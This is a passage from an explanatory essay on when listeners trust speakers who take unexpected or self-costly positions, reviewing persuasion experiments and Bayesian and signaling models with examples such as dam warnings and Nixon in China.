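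Other experiments suggest that people may also think worse of someone they suspect of a hidden motive, even when they are not convinced that the motive made any difference. This is most likely when they believe that person's actions could affect them. A shopkeeper on the high street might dislike the councillor because her husband is in the bicycle trade, while accepting that she would have said the same thing if he weren't.

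Some listeners will also supply a motive themselves. *No good deed goes unquestioned* describes how people preserve their belief in the power of self-interest by reinterpreting good deeds, which the paper calls "cynical reconstruals." A listener who thinks everyone is self-interested will assume that a speaker who gives up money wants fame, or that one who gives up fame wants a clear conscience. An unexpected position cannot earn much trust from such a listener, who can treat any sacrifice as evidence of another selfish motive.

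Expertise may not help much once people suspect a motive. According to *The Demise of Trust*, a chapter that looks back at early research on persuasion, people generally find speakers less credible when they would gain from the audience's agreement, however expert they are. For example, Joe Napolitano knew the courts well but could not persuade readers to favor leniency.

None of the experiments on suspicion involved a speaker who went against an obvious interest and then turned out to have a second one, so applying them to the councillor requires a small extrapolation. Kelley's principles already imply that a second motive should reduce the credit she gets. The experiments suggest that people, who often ignore the situation, do follow that reasoning when the situation gives someone a motive.

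### Biased speakers, dishonest speakers and changes of mind

Listeners who suspect a motive still have to decide whether it has distorted the speaker's view or made the speaker dishonest. In an ordinary advertisement, their answer may hardly matter, because either suspicion can make the speaker less credible.

The distinction between bias and dishonesty matters more when the speaker changes position. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020), in *Consuming Information from Sources Perceived as Biased versus Untrustworthy*, report that perceptions of bias and of dishonesty can then have different effects on how surprising and persuasive people find the new message. The definitions suggest why. Suppose a wine critic has praised French wine and disparaged Chilean wine for twenty years, and then recommends a Chilean bottle. Readers who thought he was sincerely prejudiced would be surprised, and the quality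 of the wine is an obvious explanation. Readers who thought he took money from French vineyards may suppose that a Chilean one now pays him more, since a dishonest person says whatever suits him and that can change.

A reputation for bias could therefore help a speaker who changes sides, although it otherwise makes them less persuasive. The critic's praise for the Chilean wine should carry more weight than the same praise from a dishonest critic, and perhaps more than praise from someone who had always liked Chilean wine. But this is true only if readers can rule out other reasons for the change. If he has just married a Chilean winemaker, readers may attribute his praise to the marriage, and his twenty years of prejudice will do little to make it more persuasive.

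Listeners may also find a speaker's combination of qualities surprising, whatever position the speaker takes. *Multiple Source Characteristics and Persuasion* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments that varied a speaker's expertise along with either likeability or honesty. People examined the arguments more closely when the qualities did not seem to belong together, as with an expert known for lying or an honest person who knows little about the subject. So listeners may closely examine even an honest speaker's arguments. The neighbours might check the farmer's figures after all if it occurred to them that he knew nothing about public spending.

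*Biased, but Expert* (2024), by Wallace, Maureen Craig and Wegener, examines a trade-off in how people see advocates who belong to a stigmatised group. They may seem both biased and expert. A wheelchair user who campaigns for ramps has an interest in the outcome, but she also knows from experience where they are needed. This may be another reason the students trusted Bill Johnston when he argued for minority scholarships. He might have seemed to know what minority students needed, as well as being loyal.

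In another 2024 article, Wallace and three colleagues studied whether speakers seem less biased when they present both sides of an issue, and found that they do only in some circumstances. Presenting both sides would be an easier way to earn trust than arguing against one's own interests, since a speaker can mention an objection and still reach the convenient conclusion. Wallace and Emma Levine also report, in a manuscript under review, that people punish false information less when it comes from biased beliefs than from dishonesty. If that is right, a speaker who turns out to be wrong has good reason to want the mistake to seem sincere.

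### When listeners distrust a sacrifice

*The Force of the Argument Source* (Herne, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022), a Finnish study, is the most direct challenge to the idea that people trust speakers who argue against their own interests. It surveyed 1,600 adults, representative of the population in age, gender and region, and 225 students. Each person rated the quality of two short political arguments from 0 to 10. Each argument came from someone who would gain from the proposal, lose from it or be unaffected. For example, a call for more wind farms came from the head of a company that built them, someone who lived near a noisy one or a middle-aged person without children.

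Respondents rated the arguments about half a point lower when the speaker would lose from the proposal than when the speaker was unaffected. On five of the six arguments, they rated speakers who would gain from it no lower than unaffected ones. Contrary to what augmentation predicts, respondents who saw a speaker as going strongly against his or her own interests also tended to find that speaker very low in credibility.

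Part of the explanation may be that many respondents did not see any sacrifice. Herne and colleagues asked how well each argument fitted the speaker's interests, from 0 (completely against them) to 10 (completely in line with them). The speakers who were supposed to be arguing against their interests averaged between 4.28 and 5.61, close to the middle of the scale. One of them, an employee of a small company who wanted it to be easier for small companies to dismiss staff, scored 5.45, and only about 36% of respondents could remember afterwards who had made the argument.

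The ratings also measure persuasion only indirectly, because respondents estimated how good people in general would find each argument. Each argument gave only one reason. Herne and colleagues held the speaker's credibility constant when they compared the ratings, which removes one of the main ways a sacrifice could help. Still, if the sacrifice was faint or respondents forgot it, that would explain finding no effect better than it explains finding a negative one.

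Herne and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have seemed irrational, so respondents suspected reasons not given in the survey. That seems likely. If a man living next to a noisy wind farm says the country needs more of them, people naturally wonder whether he rents land to the company. Respondents had only a few words about him and no way to find out. In the older experiments, people read a whole speech or interview, so they had more chance to see how someone might have arrived at an inconvenient opinion.

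Herne and colleagues' review of earlier research found good evidence that people are less persuaded by speakers who have something to gain, but no consistent advantage for speakers who argue against their interests over speakers who have no interest at all. In Wood's study, readers similarly found the surprising Jim no more persuasive than a Jim whose background they did not know. Arguing against one's interests may do little more than remove the suspicion of bias, leaving the speaker about as credible as a disinterested stranger.

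For an unexpected position to earn trust, listeners need a clear expectation of what this particular speaker will say. A surprising claim isn't enough. Research on testimony has found that people judge a source's reliability partly by whether its claims match what they expect, so a speaker who says something that sounds far-fetched can lose credibility whatever his or her interests are. Listeners also need to see that the speaker is personally giving something up. If the speaker's group bears the loss instead, they may pay closer attention to the arguments without trusting the speaker any more.

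Finally, listeners must not suspect the speaker of having another motive. This is difficult to ensure, because a listener could always think of one more. But a speaker can rule out particular suspicions, and the experiments on suspicion give some reason to expect that listeners will respond. The man beside the wind farm could begin by saying that he owns no land and that the turbines keep him awake.

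## Does the effect appear outside the laboratory?

Joe Napolitano, Jim H. and the lawyer who ran for mayor were fictional, and the people who read about them had no decision to make afterwards. Other researchers have looked for the effect with real newspapers, politicians and activists. They have often found it, but it is usually small, and some studies have not found it.

Some studies have measured whether an unexpected position makes the speaker look more honest, some whether people believe the claim, and some whether people act differently. These outcomes don't always occur together. The students in 1978 could find the lawyer sincere without being much persuaded, and a voter who comes to agree with a senator may still vote as before.

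### Newspapers that endorse the other side

The evidence closest to behaviour comes from American presidential elections. *Media Bias and Influence* (Chiang and Knight, 2011) examined whether newspaper endorsements in 2000 and 2004 changed how readers planned to vote, and whether surprising endorsements had more effect than predictable ones.

Knight and Chiang (2008) model this reasoning in the working version of *Media Bias and Influence*. In the model, voters aren't sure which candidate would make the better president, and newspapers know more than they do. A newspaper endorses the Democrat if what it has learned about him is good enough to meet its standard. Readers learn little from a left-leaning newspaper's endorsement of him because its standard is low, but a right-leaning newspaper has a high standard, so he must have impressed its editors to be endorsed.

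Suppose the bar stands at *p*, measured in standard deviations of the paper's information. A reader who knows where it stands should raise her estimate of the Democrat in proportion to

φ(*p*) / (1 − Φ(*p*))

Here φ(*p*) is the height of the normal curve at the bar, and 1 − Φ(*p*) is the area under the curve to the right of the bar, which is the chance that the paper will endorse the Democrat. The ratio is about 0.2 for a paper with a 90% chance of endorsing him, 0.8 for one with an even chance and 1.75 for one with a 10% chance. The least expected endorsement should therefore move readers about nine times as far as the most expected. The arithmetic is the same whether editors set a low bar because they sincerely prefer Democrats or because they want to help Democrats win, so the model cannot be used to separate knowledge bias from reporting bias.

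To test it, Knight and Chiang estimated each newspaper's chance of endorsing the Democrat from its owner and its readers' preferences before the endorsement. They then used daily surveys to compare readers interviewed before an endorsement with readers of the same newspaper interviewed afterwards. The sample had 32,014 people, about 12% of whom were interviewed after the endorsement. Each unit of the ratio was associated with a shift of 2.9 percentage points towards the endorsed candidate. The table shows the implied shift for some large newspapers in 2000, when the Democrat Al Gore ran against the Republican George W. Bush.

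| Newspaper | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Actual endorsement | Readers it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| Washington Post | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |

An effect on three per cent of readers is small but could matter in a close election. When Knight and Chiang treated all endorsements alike, regardless of credibility, the average effect was about one point, which they could not distinguish from zero.

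The estimate is somewhat fragile. The effect was clear in the 2004 data but not in the 2000 data alone. It became only marginally significant when Knight and Chiang allowed each paper's readers to follow their own trend during the campaign. It was no longer significant when they estimated a paper's leaning from all local residents instead of only its readers. But it was nearly twice as large among readers who called themselves moderates, who are presumably the easiest to persuade.

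Nobody asked these readers whom they had expected their newspaper to endorse, or what they thought of its editors. Brown University (2011), where Knight worked, presented the findings as a sign that voters are sophisticated about endorsements. That may be right, but people may also notice and discuss a surprising endorsement more. Either way, these findings are the best evidence that unexpected positions can change what people intend to do.

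### Republicans against a Republican rumour

In 2009 a rumour spread that President Obama's health care reform would create "death panels" to decide whether elderly and disabled people deserved treatment. It was false, but a year later a third of Americans believed it. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways of correcting it in *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015). He reasoned that in a divided country people may not trust neutral authorities much, and that a politician who speaks against his own party's interests might be more convincing.

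In May 2010 Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults. One group read nothing, and another read a news story containing the rumour. A third read the rumour followed by a correction from non-partisan bodies such as the American Medical Association. Two more groups read the rumour, the correction and a quotation from a politician, either the Republican senator John Isakson, who called the idea "nuts", or the Democratic congressman Earl Blumenauer, who called it "a blatant lie".

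Berinsky asked people whether the reform would make elderly patients discuss options including euthanasia with officials. Of those who had read only the rumour, 45% rejected it, compared with 57% with the non-partisan correction, 54% with Blumenauer added and 58% with Isakson added. The corrections led more people to reject the rumour, but their source made little difference.

The differences were larger among the 876 people who passed two checks of whether they were reading carefully. In this group, 69% rejected the rumour after reading Isakson's quotation, compared with 60% after Blumenauer's and 60% after the non-partisan correction alone. Careful readers are the right group to look at, because someone who skims the story may miss the senator's party. But a gap as large as the one between the two politicians would still arise by chance about 15% of the time.

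Isakson was also an awkward choice, because readers of the story learned that he had co-sponsored a similar proposal in the previous Congress. He was defending something close to his own idea, so his position was predictable despite his party. The same sentence also gave readers new evidence against the rumour, that Republicans had once supported such a measure, which counts no matter who mentions it. Berinsky did check the wording of the two quotations with another 1,354 people, who found them equally strong denials.

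When Berinsky questioned 699 of the careful readers again about a week later, the differences between the groups were no longer significant, mainly because more people had become unsure. He also repeated part of the experiment twice that year, using only Isakson's correction. In the October survey of 1,000 people, the correction again led more people to reject the rumour. In the July survey, reported in the *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform*, it made almost no immediate difference: 47% rejected the rumour after reading it with the correction, 43% after reading it alone, and 47% after reading nothing.

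### Republicans on climate change

Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs ran similar experiments on climate change, described in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (The Monkey Cage, 2018). They recruited 970 people for a pilot and 1,338 for a larger study through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read an article in which a Republican politician disputed climate science. Most read a version that then corrected him, citing scientists, Democrats or other Republicans.

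The Republican correction worked best on Republicans and independents. Its advantage over a scientist's correction was largest on the question of how serious climate change is, where it moved opinions by as much as 15% more. Benegal and Scruggs suggest that such corrections are persuasive because they are rare and can hurt the politicians who make them. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change.

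The larger study isolates the effect of the speaker better than Berinsky's does, because its correction used nearly the same words whoever gave it. But only about a fifth of the participants were Republicans, typically fewer than 70 per group. The group that read the Republican correction also had, by chance, more Democrats (47%) than the others (36% to 39%). Democrats accept climate science more readily, so this could make the Republican correction look more effective than it was. Comparing people of the same party avoids this imbalance.

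In the pilot, Republicans rated their agreement that the climate is changing at 7.6 out of 10 after a Republican correction, 7.2 after one from a scientific panel, and 6.5 after a Democratic one, compared with 6.4 among those who read only the denial. Across the whole pilot sample, however, agreement was slightly higher after the scientific panel's correction (8.5) than after the Republican one (8.4), so there was little reason to seek out a Republican source for a general audience.

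Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) had less success in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*. They corrected false beliefs about COVID-19, climate change and vaccines, sometimes by citing a scientific consensus. According to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for students of politics, such corrections worked no better when the reader's own party endorsed them, and an endorsement from the opposing party made them less credible. The theory can explain the second result, because a Democrat who endorses vaccines is saying what Republicans expect. The first is harder to explain, because a Republican who endorses climate science should impress Republicans, although an average over three topics and two parties could hide such an effect.

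### One of their own

A Republican who tells other Republicans that the climate is changing is taking an unexpected position, but he also belongs to their party. They may believe him because they think only strong evidence could have convinced him, or because they take their opinions from their own side. The second explanation doesn't involve knowledge bias or reporting bias, and it would work just as well for an expected position.

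The two explanations predict different responses from Democrats. To a Democratic reader, Isakson is an unexpected source from the other party, while Blumenauer is a fellow Democrat saying what she would expect. She should respond more to Blumenauer if shared identity is what persuades people, and more to Isakson if surprise is. Berinsky's appendices divide his careful readers by party, and the table gives the percentage who rejected each version of the rumour.

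| Readers and rumour | Rumour only | Non-partisan correction | With Isakson (Republican) | With Blumenauer (Democrat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, euthanasia | 67% | 68% | 85% | 78% |
| Democrats, death panels | 70% | 74% | 86% | 67% |
| Republicans, euthanasia | 25% | 39% | 61% | 49% |
| Republicans, death panels | 20% | 33% | 44% | 44% |

Democrats responded more to Isakson, the Republican, on both questions. The difference was 19 points for death panels, which would occur by chance about 2% of the time, and 7 points for euthanasia, which could easily be chance. Among Republicans, for whom Isakson had the advantages of both surprise and shared identity, he did 12 points better on one question and no better on the other. Shared identity does not seem to have added to the effect of surprise. These figures are rough, with about 70 readers in each group, but they are the best evidence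 here that unexpectedness can persuade people by itself.

Even so, Republicans most needed persuading. About two-thirds of Democrats rejected the rumour without any correction, and they may have been glad to hear an opponent admit that it was false. Republicans had to accept something inconvenient for their party, which they would expect a Democrat to say and would find surprising only from a fellow Republican. Among listeners who resist a claim, comparing politicians from two parties therefore cannot show whether a speaker persuades them by taking a surprising position or by belonging to their party. To separate the two, researchers would need a speaker whose position is surprising for some reason other than party, such as the owner of a foreign coal mine who says that coal is warming the planet.

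The climate experiments allow the same comparison among Democrats, but the result is weaker. The Monkey Cage article reports that Democrats agreed with climate science more after a Republican correction than after a Democratic one. In the pilot, though, their ratings of whether humans are responsible were nearly the same, at 7.97 and 7.93, and both were lower than the 8.36 given by Democrats who had read only the denial.

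Chiang and Knight's election study can't separate the two explanations, because they inferred a newspaper's leaning partly from its readers' preferences. A newspaper that made a surprising endorsement was therefore usually going against readers who shared its outlook. The larger effect among moderates suggests that a strong shared loyalty isn't necessary, but moderates can also be attached to their local newspaper.

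In his dissertation on news reports, Blom found that the effect of surprise depends on whether people already trust the source. He showed 1,329 American adults a headline reporting that the number of polar bears at the North Pole had grown. A third saw it attributed to CNN, a third to Fox News, and the rest saw no source. People who distrusted the network found the headline more believable when they had not expected it from that network, while people who trusted the network found it more believable when they had expected it.

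Blom argues that people expect a trusted source to say things they agree with. An unexpected statement from that source therefore tends to contradict their opinions, and it can't win them over by removing a suspicion of bias, because they had none. He described the effects as moderate, and his model explained opinions about the Fox headline better than those about the CNN one. But he measured expectancy by asking people rather than assigning it at random, so someone who already thought polar bears were thriving might have found the headline both more expected and more believable, particularly from a network whose reporting she liked. The result still fits the idea that taking an unexpected position mainly helps speakers who lack the audience's trust. A speaker who is already trusted may gain nothing from it and could become less persuasive.

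### Admiring a speaker and agreeing with one

In a short summary of his research, Berinsky (2017) wrote that politicians who speak against their party's interests "are viewed as credible sources by citizens across the ideological spectrum." That is a reasonable guess, but his experiment asked people about the rumour and the health reform, not whether they found Isakson credible. They may have thought him honest, or thought that a Republican would know whether the rumour was true.

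Support for the reform did not always rise when belief in the rumour fell, either. Among the careful readers, 51% of those who had read nothing supported the reform, against 42% of those who had read only the rumour. Support was 48% after Isakson's correction but only 37% after Blumenauer's, even though more people rejected the rumour after reading Blumenauer's correction than after reading the rumour alone. People can accept that a claim about a law is false without liking the law any better, perhaps because a Democrat's defence of it reminds some of them why they opposed it.

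Three studies by other researchers measured perceived honesty more directly. People saw political messages in which a candidate either praised an opponent or did something more usual, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. They found the candidate who praised an opponent more trustworthy and were more willing to consider voting for him, whichever party he belonged to, so shared identity can't explain the result. They may have been responding to his kindness, as people may have been with the scholarship finalist who recommended his rival. Praising an opponent also makes no claim about policy, so these studies don't show whether people would then believe what the candidate said about taxes, for example.

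Politicians can seem sincere without surprising anyone. The Bush School reports that two of its political scientists, Scott Clifford and Elizabeth Simas, found that politicians who put an issue in moral terms can seem more sincere, even to people who are sceptical of them. Candidates who took an extreme position seemed less trustworthy to some voters. An extreme position can therefore surprise voters and still reduce their trust in the speaker.

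### A convert to genetically modified crops

Mark Lynas, an environmental activist and writer, campaigned against genetically modified crops but later changed his mind, and he explained why in a 2013 speech to the Oxford Farming Conference. His case looks ideal for the theory because he contradicted both his own earlier position and the views of many of his allies.

Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, showed 727 American adults one of three video clips from the speech. In the first, Lynas only described the benefits of the crops, such as their need for less insecticide. In the second, he also said that he used to oppose them. In the third, he explained how he had changed his mind. Attitudes to genetically modified food are not divided by party in the United States, and presumably few of the viewers were environmental activists, so shared identity is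 less of a problem here than in the studies of politicians.

People who saw either clip about his conversion ended up more favourable to the crops than people who saw only the list of benefits. Lyons and colleagues had thought that explaining the change might make the message especially strong, but according to the University of Exeter's *Controversial science critics who turn into believers can sway others, research shows*, the detailed account of his reasoning was no more effective than the brief one.

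They also tested whether the conversion helped because it was a costly signal, an act that is easier for someone who believes a claim than for someone who does not, and is therefore evidence of belief. Lynas risked losing friends, standing and perhaps income, which would make little sense if he were still privately opposed. If viewers reasoned this way, they should have found him more credible, and his credibility should have accounted for their change of attitude. Instead, how strong they thought his arguments were accounted for the change, as the end of the article's full title, "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals", indicates.

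A costly signal does not have to be surprising. PsyPost's *Mehmet Oz's provocative rhetoric served as a costly signal, new study suggests* describes experiments in which people read social media posts by invented Republican candidates after a mass shooting. Some posts were inflammatory defences of gun rights and others were conciliatory. Conservatives would expect a Republican to defend guns, but a candidate who does it offensively gives up moderate votes, which can show conservatives that he is committed. Lynas's case involved both a costly signal and a surprise, so the finding that his credibility did not explain the result counts against both as reasons for trusting him.

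Lynas's viewers seem to have changed their minds without thinking any better of him. That is a problem for the attribution account in the form Wood tested, in which an unexpected position persuades people by making the speaker seem less biased. Lyons and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find more trust in converts. In a 1973 experiment, speakers who had abandoned their organisation's position seemed more trustworthy and were more persuasive. In a 1975 experiment, people preferred to hear about alcohol from a reformed alcoholic rather than a lifelong teetotaller, though the reformed alcoholic also had the advantage of knowing what drinking is like.

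This weakens the attribution account less than the title suggests, however, because augmentation was always supposed to make people give more weight to the facts. A viewer might think that it must have taken very good evidence to change this man's mind, and might express that on a questionnaire by rating his arguments highly rather than the man himself. The attribution account could then be right about the inference and wrong only in supposing that it has to improve the speaker's reputation. This would also fit Petty and colleagues' finding that people who argue against their own group make readers think harder without winning more trust.

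A simpler explanation is that the arguments were better. The clips about his conversion included his old objections to the crops and his answers to them, and people generally find a message that answers objections more persuasive than one that ignores them. Lyons gave this explanation when Exeter announced the results. A speaker who had never opposed the crops could have answered the same objections. Lyons and colleagues did not vary the quality of the arguments separately, so they could not measure how closely viewers scrutinized the message, and it remains a guess that the conversion made viewers think harder.

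The comparison may also have understated the effect of surprise. Even viewers of the plain clip saw a title page that introduced Lynas as the author of two books about the climate crisis and said that he was in favour of genetically modified food. Anyone who expects environmentalists to oppose such food would have found that surprising. If the surprise made him seem more honest, it did so in all three groups, so comparing them could not show it. A cleaner test would show everyone the same clip, including the objections and answers, and tell only half of the viewers that the speaker had once opposed genetically modified food.

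## How much should a careful listener change their mind?

The experiments show how people respond to a speaker's motives, but not whether they respond too much or too little. Judging that requires a standard. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, provides one, because it gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds instead of percentages. A 20% chance that a claim is true is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and the rule is a single multiplication:

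odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A statement's likelihood ratio is the chance that the speaker would make it if it were true, divided by the chance that they would make it if it were false.

Suppose a resident of a town below an old dam thinks there is a 20% chance that the dam has a dangerous crack. Then an engineer who works for the dam's owner announces that it does. He will probably lose his job for this, so many engineers in his position would keep quiet even about a real crack. He might, for example, speak up with probability 0.40 if the crack were real and 0.04 if it were not. The second probability is above zero because he could have misread his instruments or hold a grudge. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the resident's odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, which is a probability of 71%.

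Suppose instead that the warning came from a contractor who sells flood barriers. He profits from alarm, so he would give the warning with probability 0.90 if the crack were real and 0.80 if it were not. The ratio is only 1.125, so the resident should move from 20% to 22%.

The contractor reports more of the real cracks than the engineer does, but his reports are much weaker evidence because he also reports so many cracks that don't exist. Discounting and augmentation both depend on this false-alarm rate, which rises when the speaker has a motive to give the warning and falls when he has a motive to keep quiet.

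These probabilities are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If engineers with grudges were common enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 0.04 to 0.10, the ratio would fall to 4 and the resident's confidence in the warning should rise only to 50%. Even at 71%, an engineer who gave up his job to warn the town has a 29% chance of being wrong about the dam.

### When the speaker's motive is unclear

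Often a listener does not know which kind of speaker she is hearing. Suppose the resident hears the warning from a man on the radio, and before he speaks she thinks he is equally likely to be like the engineer or like the contractor. She should settle on 28%, rather than the figure of about 47% she would get by averaging 71% and 22%.

If 1,000 towns have an engineer and 1,000 have a contractor, and 200 dams in each group have cracks, the engineers give 112 warnings, 80 of them true, and the contractors give 820, 180 of them true. Of the 932 warnings, 260 (28%) are true and 820 (88%) come from contractors. So a warning should change the resident's mind about the speaker as well as the dam. The chance that the speaker is a contractor rises from 50% to 88%, because contractors gain from alarm and raise it much more often.

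The examples so far have involved only reporting bias. Suppose the warning comes instead from a retired hydrologist who spent her career studying dam failures. She has nothing to sell and says exactly what she thinks, but she has seen so many disasters that she tends to see cracks where there are none. She would give the warning with probability 0.90 if the crack were real and 0.70 if it were not. Her ratio is about 1.29, so the resident should move to 24%. Despite her honesty, her warning is only slightly stronger evidence than the contractor's.

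| Speaker | Warns if the crack is real | Warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, who pays for warning | 0.40 | 0.04 | 10 | 71% | 14% |
| Contractor, who gains from warning | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 22% | 11% |
| Engineer or contractor, equally likely | 0.65 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 28% | 13% |
| Hydrologist, sincere but biased | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 24% | 8% |

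The dispute over AI developers' warnings is largely about which row they belong in.

The last column matters because silence is evidence too. Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves that the beliefs a rational listener might hold after hearing from a speaker, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the belief she started with. If the contractor is nearly certain to give a warning, hearing it can raise her belief only a little, but not hearing it should lower her belief a good deal. A resident who becomes more alarmed whenever the contractor warns her should therefore become calmer when he doesn't.

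### Ten warnings from the same kind of speaker

If ten hydrologists say that the dam has a crack, the resident should multiply her odds by 1.29 ten times only if the hydrologists make their mistakes independently, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from another more likely. In that case, her probability would rise to 76%, higher than it was after she heard the engineer alone.

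Specialists in dam failures may not be independent in this way. If all ten entered the field because the same famous disaster frightened them, and learned from the same textbook, whatever misleads one of them will mislead the others. In the extreme case, either all of them give the warning or none does, so ten warnings are no stronger evidence than one, and the resident's estimate should be 24%. If the ten belong to two schools of thought whose mistakes are independent, they count as two witnesses, and her estimate should be 29%.

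The way witnesses are chosen can weaken the evidence further. A television producer who wants drama might invite only hydrologists who have already said the dam is cracked. As long as the country has ten such hydrologists, ten will appear whether or not the crack exists. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the resident learns nothing from their number.

A hydrologist who disagrees with her colleagues is much more informative. She would see no crack with probability 0.10 if there were one and 0.30 if there were not, so her reassurance multiplies the odds of a crack by one third, enough to cancel four independent warnings from her colleagues.

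### When talk is cheap

Economists have asked what a speaker would say if he knew his listeners were reasoning like this. They call a statement cheap talk when sending one message is no harder or riskier for the speaker than sending another. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, contrasts a telephone message from an old friend with the diploma on a doctor's wall. The friend can say anything in the message with almost no effort, but the doctor faces heavy penalties if her diploma is false.

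Little's analysis shows that listeners have no reason to react to a speaker who wants only to be believed and can say anything without penalty. If one message made them do more of what he wanted, he would send it whatever he knew. A contractor who cared only about sales would be in this position, and his warning would have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

Most speakers care at least a little about whether their listeners make the right decision. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel showed that a speaker whose aims partly match the listener's can still pass on some information, but only in coarse categories. In a simple case of their model, the town's flood officer knows how bad the danger is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. Residents want to spend $1,000 on defences for each point on the scale, but she wants them to spend $10,000 more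 than that in total.

She cannot credibly give residents the exact score. If they believed her, she would add ten to it. They would expect that and subtract ten, so she would add twenty, and so on. But she can credibly say "low" or "high" if everyone understands that "low" means below 30 and "high" means above it. Residents who hear "low" will spend 15, the average of the scores below 30, and residents who hear "high" will spend 65. When the true score is 30, she wants them to spend 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. When the score is lower she prefers 15, and when it is higher she prefers 65, so she has no reason to lie.

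When this officer calls the danger "high", the listener therefore learns only that it is over 30. If the officer wanted residents to spend 25 thousand dollars more than they would like, the line would fall to zero, and nothing she said would be informative. Crawford and Sobel found more generally that the best possible communication between the two sides becomes more informative as their preferences become more alike.

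The situation is different again when listeners can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, communication in which people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Little explains why silence is hard to maintain in the second case. Suppose the officer is free to publish an inspection report, and residents think she would do so only if the score were above 50. If she publishes nothing, they will assume a score of about 25. An officer with a score of 40 would rather publish than let them think that. Once she does, residents will find silence even more reassuring, so officers with lower scores will want to publish too.

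A listener should be suspicious of someone who raises an alarm, says that he has proof and does not show it, but only if the listener knows that the speaker has the proof and is free to publish it. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement, for example, may have a good reason to leave out his measurements.

### Why cost alone is not enough

The engineer's warning is strong evidence because he makes a sacrifice to give it, but a sacrifice is not necessarily informative. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) uses an example about education to show when it is. Employers can see how much education an applicant has, but not how able the applicant is. Able workers produce 2 units and less able workers produce 1, and employers pay each person what they expect that person to produce. An amount of education *y* costs less able workers *y* in money, time and effort, but costs able workers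 only half as much.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone who reaches a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it raises a worker's pay by 1. For a less able worker, the cost of reaching it equals the level itself, so he won't do it if the level is above 1. An able worker's cost is half that, so she will do it if the level is below 2. Any level between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything. If education cost everyone the same, both groups would make the same choice and employers could learn nothing from it.

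Losing his job is evidence of the engineer's beliefs for the same reason. If he believes the dam is cracked, he might save his neighbours' lives by giving up his salary, but otherwise he gains nothing by it. If a rival firm has already offered him a better job, he loses little by giving the warning whether or not he believes it, so its likelihood ratio is lower. Similarly, the contractor's heavy spending on billboards about the dam is no evidence of a crack if he expects to recover the money from sales whether or not the crack exists.

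The risk of dismissal makes a warning more believable, but it also makes honest warnings rarer. The engineer would keep quiet about 60% of real cracks, so his silence lowers the resident's belief only from 20% to 14%. If the law protected him from dismissal, he might give the warning 80% of the time when the crack was real and 20% of the time when it was not. His warning would then raise her belief only to 50%, but his silence would lower it to 6%, and the town would hear about twice as many real cracks.

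### Advisers who object to what they usually like

A biased speaker can be more useful than a neutral one if he might say something unexpected. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that a rational person may do better to consult sources that share her bias, even if they are no easier to consult and she doesn't enjoy agreement.

Suppose the councillor is 80% sure that closing the high street to cars would help the shops, and will go ahead unless she comes to think the closure is more likely to hurt them. A neutral consultant gives the right advice three times out of four. If he advises against the closure, her estimate of the chance of harm should rise from 20% to 43%. She would go ahead whatever he advised, so she has no reason to pay him for advice.

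An old friend from the cycling charity likes almost every closure. She objects to 40% of the harmful ones and 5% of the good ones. If good and bad closures count equally, her advice is right about 68% of the time, which is worse than the consultant's 75%. But if she objects to this one, the chance of harm rises to 67%, and the councillor should drop the plan. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where a biased adviser's unexpected objection can alert a leader to the dangers of a proposal.

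This does not always justify listening only to friends. The councillor benefits only if her friend would object to a bad closure, and approval from a friend who approves of everything has a likelihood ratio of 1. Advisers can also affect one another. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who sometimes does better by leaving out an adviser who shares her views, because this keeps a better-informed but more biased adviser truthful.

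The same reasoning may explain why it took Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, to open American relations with communist China. In Cukierman and Tommasi's *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998), politicians know more than voters about what a policy would achieve, but voters are unsure how much a proposal reflects that knowledge rather than the politician's ideology. Under some conditions, a governing party is more likely to be re-elected if it proposes a policy that is out of character.

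A simplified version of their model shows the size of the effect. Put policies towards China on a scale from 0, the most hostile, to 10, the most friendly. Voters expect a dove to propose 7 and a hawk to propose 3. If either proposes 8, the gap between the proposal and what voters expected could come from new facts or from a change in the politician's own preferences. Voters should credit the facts with this share of the gap:

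variance of the facts / (variance of the facts + variance of the politician's preferences)

If the two are equally variable, the share is a half, so the dove's proposal should move voters' idea of what the facts require by 0.5 points and the hawk's identical proposal should move it by 2.5. If hawks often changed their minds for party-political reasons, the share would be smaller and the hawk would lose much of this advantage.

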